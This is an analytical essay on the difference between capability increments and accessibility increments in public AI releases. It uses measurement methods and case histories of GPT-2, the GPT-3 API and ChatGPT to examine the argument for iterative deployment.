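# Capability increments and accessibility increments in public AI releases

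## The two kinds of increment and how they are measured

A capability increment extends what AI can do. For example, a company might train a model stronger than any before it and open it to a few partner organisations, in which case hardly anyone notices a difference in daily life. An accessibility increment lets more people use a capability that already exists. If the company takes a model that programmers have been using for a year and puts it on a free web page, millions of people can start using it for the first time. News reports tend to call both events "a new AI release".

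A capability increment is the gain in what a new AI system can do over the best previous system. An accessibility increment is the gain in how many people can use a given capability, and in how cheaply and easily they can use it. Most releases bring some of each. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, is the standard example of a small capability increment with a large accessibility increment. It ran on a model close to one that developers could already use, but it reached an estimated 100 million people in two months.

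The distinction matters for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems publicly and often so that developers and society can adjust gradually. Its advocates want each step to be small, but a release can add little capability while greatly expanding access, or the reverse. Their advice is hard to follow until it is clear which kind of increment should be small.

### Measuring capability

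The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, scored by the share of questions a model gets right. The difference between an old model's score and a new one's is a first estimate of the capability increment. The estimate fails once models get nearly everything right, because a better model can then no longer score much higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years.

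One way around the problem is to use a composite index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI works out which benchmarks are harder from the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, gets 150. A single number makes sense only if models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. Epoch AI checked this on 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models in the same order. That is high enough to justify an index, though a model can still lead in one field and lag in another. The scale has no natural zero, much like degrees Celsius,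 so GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not make it 15% more capable.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses capability as a length of time in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times represent capable people who are new to the project,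 such as freelancers, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

Hours are easier to grasp than index points, and they show how uncertain a single increment can be. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its horizon could be anywhere from barely longer than the older model's to thirteen times as long. METR had few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

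The trend over many models is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between two models' horizons does not change, so a ratio is safer to quote than a number of hours.

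However, the same ratio between time horizons may represent a different gain in capability as tasks get longer. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the relation between human time and difficulty is approximately linear for the tasks available so far, which take up to about 30 hours, but there is no reason to assume that this holds for longer tasks. If difficulty rises more slowly or more steeply with length beyond that range, a doubling of the horizon would represent a smaller or larger gain in capability, respectively, than it does now.

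All of these measures favour work that a computer can mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the results: AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), makes the same criticism much more strongly. It compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google gave for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that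 gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure these horizons. Still, an increment that is large on a benchmark can be much smaller in office work.

### Measuring access

Counting users is the most direct way to measure access, but it is crude because someone who tried a chatbot once counts as much as someone who works with it all day. Measuring frequency of use helps distinguish them. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, which a head count could miss.

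Price is easier to track. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over time. In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the benchmarks, the price of a fixed level of performance fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

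Prices fall fastest when models first reach a level of capability. Roodman and Bye estimate the drop at 66% a quarter at that point, which compounds to 75-fold a year, and at 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach the level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. So an accessibility increment in price tends to follow closely behind a capability increment. One reader, Nils H. Lehr, objected in a comment on the article that AI companies lose money and that investors are paying for part of the fall. This matters less for access than for judging how good the technology is, at least while investors keep paying.

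Price also affects how capability is measured. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, perform better when more money is spent on running them. *The Price of Progress* notes that one record score by OpenAI on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI reportedly cost 3,000 dollars to run. Such a result shows what the best system can do for a buyer with that budget, but other users can't get the same performance until the price falls.

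Interfaces, usage limits and downloadable weights make up much of the rest. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without asking its developer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that debates about "open" and "closed" models confuse releasing a component with making it usable. It divides access into three dimensions. Resourcing covers the hardware and money a user needs. Anyone may download the weights of DeepSeek v3, for example, but running them takes about $256,000 worth of processors. Usability covers the technical skill needed. A chat window lets people with no training do things that once took a programmer. Utility covers whether the system is useful to a particular population once they can reach it. Meta's Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages, so a Ukrainian speaker gets less from it than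 a Spanish speaker does.

Solaiman and colleagues compared four leading models as of early 2025. Prices are per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Model | Weights | Processors needed to run it privately | Hosted price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Downloadable | About $300,000 | $5 / $16 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Downloadable | About $256,000 | $0.27 / $1.10 |
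| GPT-4 | Closed | Not possible | $10 / $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | Not possible | $3 / $15 |

For a person with ten dollars and no servers, the closed Claude model was more accessible than the open Llama one. A university with its own computing cluster might find the Llama model more accessible, because it could run a private copy that has no usage limits and that the developer cannot change or withdraw. Developers who host a model can restrict it by age and country, cap requests, and block accounts. By changing any of these settings, they can produce or reverse an accessibility increment without changing the model.

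### How cheaper computation produces both

The two increments often share a cause. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, and in 2021 it cost $5. Chips had become cheaper for the work they do, and better algorithms needed less of that work. Pilz and colleagues write the relation as

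p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested in training, f_h converts money into computing operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Both functions rise over time.

Their graph plots investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. The curve rises because more money buys a better model. As efficiency improves, the curve shifts up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect, since any given level of performance now costs less and more actors can afford it. The upward shift, called the performance effect, means that each actor gets a better model for the same investment.

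Pilz and colleagues describe how three actors, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, reach some "Capability X". The large investor reaches it first, the company after another round of improvements, and the individual after a third, by which time the large investor is well ahead again. Capabilities therefore spread while the leader keeps its lead, except on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the leader can't improve any further and the others catch up.

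Only part of the performance effect is a capability increment. The best existing system improves when the large investor moves up, whereas an individual who moves up gains access to something that others already had. The basic model also assumes that actors can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption, because an API (an interface through which programmers send requests to a hosted model) or a set of published weights lets people skip the training cost. Access can therefore jump overnight, while the curve on the graph moves over months and years.

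### A rough formula for exposure

To compare the two increments in one currency, take

exposure = users × uses per user × what each use can do

In an invented example, 10,000 programmers each send a model ten requests a week, and the work one request can do has a value of 1. Weekly exposure is 100,000. The developer then opens a slightly better version, with a value of 1.1, to ten million people who use it equally often. Exposure rises to 110 million, 1,100 times the original figure. If the developer had instead doubled the model's capability and kept it among the same programmers, exposure would have risen to 200,000.

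A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Cotra estimated that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, so capability growth alone would have taken more than five years to match the effect of opening a web page in this example.

That comparison is only a rough guide, because multiplying the terms treats a thousand small uses as equal to one very large use, and for many purposes they are not. METR makes the same point about its own unit. A model that can solve a thousand one-hour maths problems does not have a thousand-hour horizon, because it is doing a one-hour task a thousand times. If the concern is one long and difficult attack, ten million people with a weak model may add less danger than one person with a strong model.

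The terms also depend on each other. Below some level of quality, nobody uses a system, however cheap it is. Pilz and colleagues give the example of language models, which struggle to produce coherent sentences when trained with little computation but become good enough to run a chatbot when trained with more. Near such a threshold, a modest capability increment can bring in millions of users, and an observer who looked only at the interface would attribute too much of that growth to it. Well above the threshold, the same gain may attract hardly anyone and may not even change what each use achieves. For example, a voice-controlled device with a fixed list of commands gains nothing from a model that recognizes rare words more accurately.

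Post-training makes the two kinds of increment even harder to separate. A model fresh from its main training only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into a model that follows instructions. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. Afterwards, people who aren't skilled at phrasing requests can use the model, which is a gain in access. Its benchmark scores may also rise, because a model that doesn't address the question gets no marks even if it was capable of answering correctly. METR also picks a scaffold for each model before testing it, meaning the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, so its scores measure the model and the scaffold together. A workable rule is that if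 an expert could already get the same result from the older system with effort, most of the gain is in access.

### Developers and society as learners

Iterative deployment is supposed to teach both developers and society, though a release that serves one well can serve the other badly. In iterative learning, developers find a system's faults while it is in use and correct them before the next, stronger system arrives. In societal adaptation, society changes its laws, institutions, defences and habits to reduce the harm or increase the benefit of a capability.

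Developers need a large amount of varied use to find rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000. A thousand testers holding ten conversations each have about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten million users with one conversation a day will run into it about a hundred times daily. Pilz and colleagues expect that some dangerous capabilities may likewise come to light only after a model is widely available. A big accessibility increment is useful for finding such problems, provided that the developer still hosts the model and can repair it, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Heavy use of today's model cannot expose faults that will arrive only with a more capable one.

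Society mostly needs time to adapt, and parliaments do not legislate faster in proportion to the number of people using a model. Pilz and colleagues argue that the success of protective measures depends on the adaptation buffer, which is the time between the leading developers' discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or careless actors. They want developers to use this time to inform governments and to put their strongest models to work on defence, for instance by finding security holes before weaker models can exploit them. That requires a capability increment with restricted access. Habits are harder to prepare in this way, since teachers and office workers learn what a chatbot gets wrong largely by using one. The buffer may also be of little help in some fields, such as biotechnology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a much better model might not find a cure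 for a biological agent that a weaker model helped to design.

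## GPT-2 and GPT-3: stronger models opened to the public slowly

In February 2019 OpenAI tried to create an adaptation buffer by publishing only the smallest of the four versions it had trained of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI held back the others because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate someone in an email or fill social media with abuse. Larger versions write more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful for these purposes too. It released the rest over the next nine months.

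| Parameters (number of weights) | Released in 2019 | Mean credibility score from readers, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not tested |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

All four versions of GPT-2 already existed inside OpenAI by February, so the capability increment was complete. The staged release divided access into four steps, and at each step OpenAI could decide to wait longer before releasing the next size.

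Solaiman and colleagues hoped the delay would give OpenAI time to study each model size before releasing a larger one, which is iterative learning. They also hoped it would give other researchers time to prepare defences and the public time to get used to trusting what it read a little less, which is societal adaptation.

### What OpenAI and its partners studied

OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to the larger versions under negotiated agreements. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first experiments, a person picked the better outputs. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

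For the follow-up, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor because a large spam or disinformation campaign would probably be automated. OpenAI used each of the three larger versions to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Two hundred people per version each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into the scores in the table. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant.

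In November OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the largest version. The averages may understate the risk, since a propagandist can generate many stories and keep the best. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the largest version full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next size down, though this small gap could be due to chance. Some readers couldn't follow the logic of their story, and some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it.

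Automatic detection worked better, though not well enough to use alone. A simple detector based on word frequencies was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest, on a test where guessing would be right half the time. A stronger detector, built on another language model, reached about 95% for the largest version. If a website received a million posts a day and GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of them, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so fewer than one flag in six would be correct. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

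OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, largely because of the press coverage, but most of them seemed to know little about machine learning. It found no large-scale misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring could miss governments and skilled criminals. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was feasible. They trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and it then produced propaganda in the style of four ideologies.

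Solaiman and colleagues also warned that someone would eventually build an easy public interface for generating text in bulk, which would help attackers without technical skills. A retrospective by one of their co-authors, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), largely supports this. Every misuse that OpenAI listed in 2019 did happen, but mostly years later with much better models, and at scale only once there were simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. Clark writes that OpenAI had imagined an attacker about as skilled and well funded as itself, and that few such organisations exist. OpenAI predicted the right misuses but got the timing wrong, because widespread misuse required a larger capability increment and a much larger accessibility increment than GPT-2 provided.

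The buffer also depended on what other developers did. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model. By the time OpenAI released its largest version in November, other developers had already released larger language models. OpenAI had kept to its schedule partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Clark suspects that the delay provoked some of the replications by people who wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. A leak can end a buffer even sooner. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

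### GPT-3 and the waiting list

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API to models from its next family, GPT-3. The largest had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Most AI systems of the time did one job, whereas a programmer could give GPT-3 a new task by putting a few examples in the request. It sometimes failed, especially on complex tasks, but one model could now serve many different products. This was a large capability increment. Access became narrower in one respect, because anyone could download GPT-2 but programmers had to apply to use GPT-3 and wait.

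OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. Selling access would pay for its research, small companies could not run such a large model themselves, and a hosted model would let OpenAI cut off people who misused it. Developers had to pass a review before their applications could go live. Reviewers asked who the users would be, how the developer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. An application that let people generate any text they liked, in any quantity, was harder to approve than one with a narrow purpose.

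These rules restricted chatbots in particular. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone replied that open-ended conversational AI was not allowed because users might become attached to it, misuse it or rely on it for medical or legal advice. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, had already built such a chatbot, called Samantha, and let other people customise it. One man turned it into an imitation of his dead fiancée. NDTV reported that OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the project or close it, and that he refused to install an automated monitoring tool. He announced the end of Samantha in September 2021. Another developer complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that a rule change had made a half-finished product unacceptable.

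Use of GPT‑3 grew despite the restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day through more than 300 applications in March 2021. OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, crediting its improved safeguards, and developers in supported countries could start using the model immediately (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI still banned several kinds of content, including political campaigning and most adult material.

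OpenAI learned things about misuse from the API that it had not learned from the GPT-2 studies. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had mainly prepared for political disinformation. It then stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles. In a pilot study, the limit had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater danger.

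Some of the lessons concerned the model itself. OpenAI had treated GPT-3 as a research project and had not filtered its training data as thoroughly as it later wished. Academic safety tests often did not match the problems it saw in practice, so it developed its own. It also found that developers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version with post-training, although it had originally done that work for safety research. OpenAI learned these lessons iteratively, with tens of thousands of developers, far fewer people than would later use ChatGPT.

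Most of the public seems to have noticed little. People who used one of the 300 applications did not need to know which model wrote the text. Even specialists could miss how open GPT-3 already was. *The Playground is Open* (Winters, 2022), written for the privacy group EPIC a week after ChatGPT appeared, describes OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying GPT-3, as newly available to the general public. But for a year, people in supported countries had already been able to sign up without joining a waiting list. This is only one article, but most people followed AI policy less closely than its author, who did so professionally.

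### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI turned this experience into a general policy, which *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI considered it very difficult to plan for AGI without practical experience. It therefore wanted to deploy weaker systems first and learn from them while the stakes were still fairly low. Otherwise, developers might face situations where their first attempt had to succeed.

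Part of this argument is about small capability increments. If each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, the faults of one are a good guide to the faults of the next, and an unexpected failure is likely to do less damage. A developer could follow this advice with a few thousand testers instead of millions of users, provided the testers used the system in varied ways and the next system was not too different.

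OpenAI's other reasons concerned public contact with AI. It wanted people, policymakers and institutions to experience AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, so that they could adjust the economy and introduce regulation. It also expected wide access to lead to more research, new ideas and less concentrated power. A company could pursue these aims through accessibility increments alone.

The two aims can work against each other. thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that ChatGPT set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it. If wide access attracts money for training, the next capability increment may be larger or come sooner.

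OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, restates both parts of the argument. It says the steady increase in models' usefulness is good because the world can then experience "incrementally better capabilities". Frequent releases stop a developer's unreleased progress from building up and reaching the public all at once, but they do not guarantee small increments. If a new training method produces a much stronger model, the first release that uses it will be a large step, even if the previous release was recent.

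Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised this problem in an interview for Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones. In 2023 it suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, which would directly constrain the capability increment. Similar proposals reappeared in 2026.

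### The dispute over GPT-2

In the 2025 document, OpenAI also reinterpreted the GPT-2 release. It said it had once expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, developers could practise for it only by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected progress to be continuous, so developers would make the next system safe by learning from the one already in use.

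Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he concedes that releasing the full model immediately would probably have been fine, but not that it would have been responsible given what OpenAI knew in 2019.

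Brundage's larger worry was that if OpenAI treated past caution as a mistake because no disaster followed, its staff might need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could delay a future release. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, so its position here comes only from the document. In it, OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release and mentions restricting them to trusted users or controlled settings.

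The 2019 evidence favours Brundage's view of OpenAI's motives. Solaiman and colleagues justified the delay by citing specific kinds of misuse, and they planned to use findings from smaller versions when deciding about larger ones. Brundage was a co-author, so this is partly his own account, but he helped write the paper six years before the dispute.

It is harder to judge whether the caution was proportionate. Clark, another co-author, now thinks that OpenAI made strong claims based on too few experiments, and that it could not predict when the harms would arrive or how serious they would be. His criticism of the evidence for the delay does not show that OpenAI should have published everything on the first day. Its critics wanted downloadable weights, which nobody could have recalled if the critics had turned out to be wrong. Similarly, thezvi argues that a company can release more boldly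 when it hosts the model and can switch it off. By that standard, the GPT-3 API was a better form of iterative deployment than the GPT-2 release.

### Whom the slow opening prepared

The slow opening prepared some people outside OpenAI, mostly specialists who already followed the field. Researchers built detectors, other developers tried staged releases of their own, and OpenAI testified in the US Congress in June 2019 about synthetic media. But an adaptation buffer helps only people who know about the capability and see a reason to act. Solaiman and colleagues had also hoped to give the general public time to adapt, but the public had little reason to change its habits. ChatGPT surprised many people even though GPT-2 was almost four years old by then.

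The public may have missed little. GPT-2's longer texts often drifted into nonsense, and OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, so there was not yet much to adapt to. Nobody can know how society would have reacted if OpenAI had put GPT-3 on a free web page in 2020. The two releases are weak evidence about whether public contact helps society adapt, because most of the public had hardly any contact with either model.

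A different choice of early users might have spread the preparation more widely. OpenAI selected its own research partners for GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that more kinds of use are discovered and auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing access. Such a board could admit schools or consumer groups as well as laboratories, but everyone else would still have to rely on the reports of a few early users.

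Even OpenAI's preparation had a gap. It learned a great deal about spam, content filters and developers' behaviour from the uses it allowed or had to stop. Its restrictions on open-ended chatbots probably prevented some harm, but they also gave it little chance to study, on a large scale, how ordinary people behave in long conversations with a model.

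## ChatGPT: a familiar model opened to everyone

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, on a free web page. Anyone who created an account could ask it questions in ordinary language and reply to its answers. This was OpenAI's first chance to watch large numbers of ordinary people talk to one of its models at length. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a research preview to collect feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses, and described it as the latest step in iterative deployment.

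### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Programmers could already use several models closely related to the one behind ChatGPT. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, used OpenAI's documentation to trace how these models developed from one another.

| Model | Available from | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | June 2020 | Base model that continues text |
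| text-davinci-001 (InstructGPT) | January 2022 | Post-training on good example answers |
| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | New base model, trained on text and program code |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | Post-training on example answers, applied to the new base |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | RLHF and training on conversations |

The original GPT-3 was awkward to use. In many of Ye and colleagues' tests, it gave few or no usable answers unless the request ended with the word "Answer". Programmers learned such tricks, but most other people would probably have given up.

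OpenAI first dealt with this through post-training. For text-davinci-001, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model on these answers and on model outputs that raters scored seven out of seven. OpenAI then switched to a stronger base model, whose training data included billions of lines of code, and named the new generation GPT-3.5. The last model before ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, added RLHF. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covers the launches of text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which came two days apart.

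ChatGPT's own training had three stages. In the first, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with access to replies suggested by a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the older InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and trained the chatbot to imitate the combined data. In the second stage, trainers ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which replies people would prefer. In the third, the reward model scored the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI trained the chatbot further to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

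The launch post illustrates the difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT with a trick question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then described what might have surprised him in 2015.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a January 2023 interview that ChatGPT's model had been in the API for about ten months before the launch. Whether that is right depends on what counts as the same model. Ten months before the launch, OpenAI had just released text-davinci-001. Heaven (2023) writes in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review) that this early InstructGPT was already a version of GPT-3.5, whereas Ye and colleagues trace it to the original GPT-3. The launch post fits Ye and colleagues' account better, because it dates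 the end of GPT-3.5's training to early 2022, which would have left very little time for post-training. On their account, when ChatGPT launched, programmers had had access to a model that followed instructions for ten months, to ChatGPT's generation of base model for about eight, and to a version of that base with RLHF for two days.

### The capability increment

Post-training produced a large gain, as measured by people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using requests that customers had sent to the API. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

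However, part of that gain was in access, because an expert could already have got that part from GPT-3 by prompting it carefully. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, raters preferred InstructGPT only 71% of the time. An even split would be 50%, so the prompt removed about two-fifths of InstructGPT's advantage.

Ye and colleagues measured something closer to raw capability. They ran six models on 21 datasets, covering tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable and answering questions about a passage. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that OpenAI added to the API in March 2023, to represent ChatGPT. It may differ from the model ChatGPT launched with, because OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times in between. The table gives three of their results, all from requests that included three worked examples. Scores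 are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Opinions in laptop reviews | Questions about a passage | Finding names in news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 83.3 | 85.4 | 35.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | 85.4 | 82.7 | 61.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 85.9 | 89.6 | 57.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 90.8 | 80.7 | 57.7 |

The newest model did best on one of these tasks, worst on another, and tied with its predecessor on the third. Ye and colleagues judged gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 about equal on most tasks in the full set. They viewed the earlier change from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 similarly, and concluded that RLHF makes answers more like a person's without adding much ability. There were exceptions, such as another test of finding names, where the score rose from about 36 to 54 when OpenAI introduced RLHF.

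Some of the low scores are partly due to how the tests mark answers, which penalizes the full-sentence replies that made the model pleasant to talk to. On questions about a passage, gpt-3.5-turbo matched the expected answer word for word only 28% of the time without worked examples, and 64% of the time with three. Ye and colleagues explain that a chat model tends to reply in complete sentences, which often contain the right answer but don't match it exactly.

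The tests may also miss improvements that mattered to users, who mostly wanted letters, explanations or working code rather than lists of names. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that text-davinci-003 scored higher on human preference ratings than the earlier InstructGPT models, according to *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*. For someone drafting an email, the last steps were probably larger than the table shows.

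The gain since 2020 was much larger than any of these last steps. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, the original GPT-3 got 43.9% of questions right, and OpenAI later reported 70% for GPT-3.5. Guessing would give 25%. Someone who had last tried GPT-3 in 2020 would have found ChatGPT far more capable, while a programmer who had tried text-davinci-003 two days earlier would have noticed mainly the conversational format. Most of the public had tried neither, so they saw two and a half years of progress all at once.

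### The accessibility increment

ChatGPT removed several obstacles at once. The API charged for every token, while the ChatGPT preview was free. Serious use of the API required some programming. OpenAI's Playground didn't, but it was a page for developers with a choice of models and settings, whereas ChatGPT had one text box.

The chat format also meant that people no longer had to get their request right the first time. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who helped build the chatbot, told Heaven that it guessed more readily what users meant, and that they could reach what they wanted by going back and forth. If the first answer was too long or missed the point, the user could say so. With older models, a user who got a poor first answer usually had to rewrite the prompt, and a beginner might not know what was wrong with it. Wording still mattered after the launch. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT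 might fail to answer a question but succeed after a slight rephrasing, and that it usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking.

OpenAI's staff did not expect much of a response. According to a news article that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) reported over a million on 6 December. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users after two months.

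Tens of thousands of developers had used OpenAI's models directly before ChatGPT, so reaching 100 million users was at least a thousandfold increase in direct use. This somewhat overstates the growth in access, because other people had already used applications built on GPT-3. Even so, the capability increment between text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT was far smaller by any plausible estimate.

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) dates that milestone to July 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September. The January 2023 figure counted monthly users, which is a looser measure, so the audience has grown more than twelvefold since then. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculates that about one user in twelve pays. Most of the audience still uses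 free access, but the 2022 launch doesn't explain all of the growth, since today's models are far more capable.

### How OpenAI judged the release

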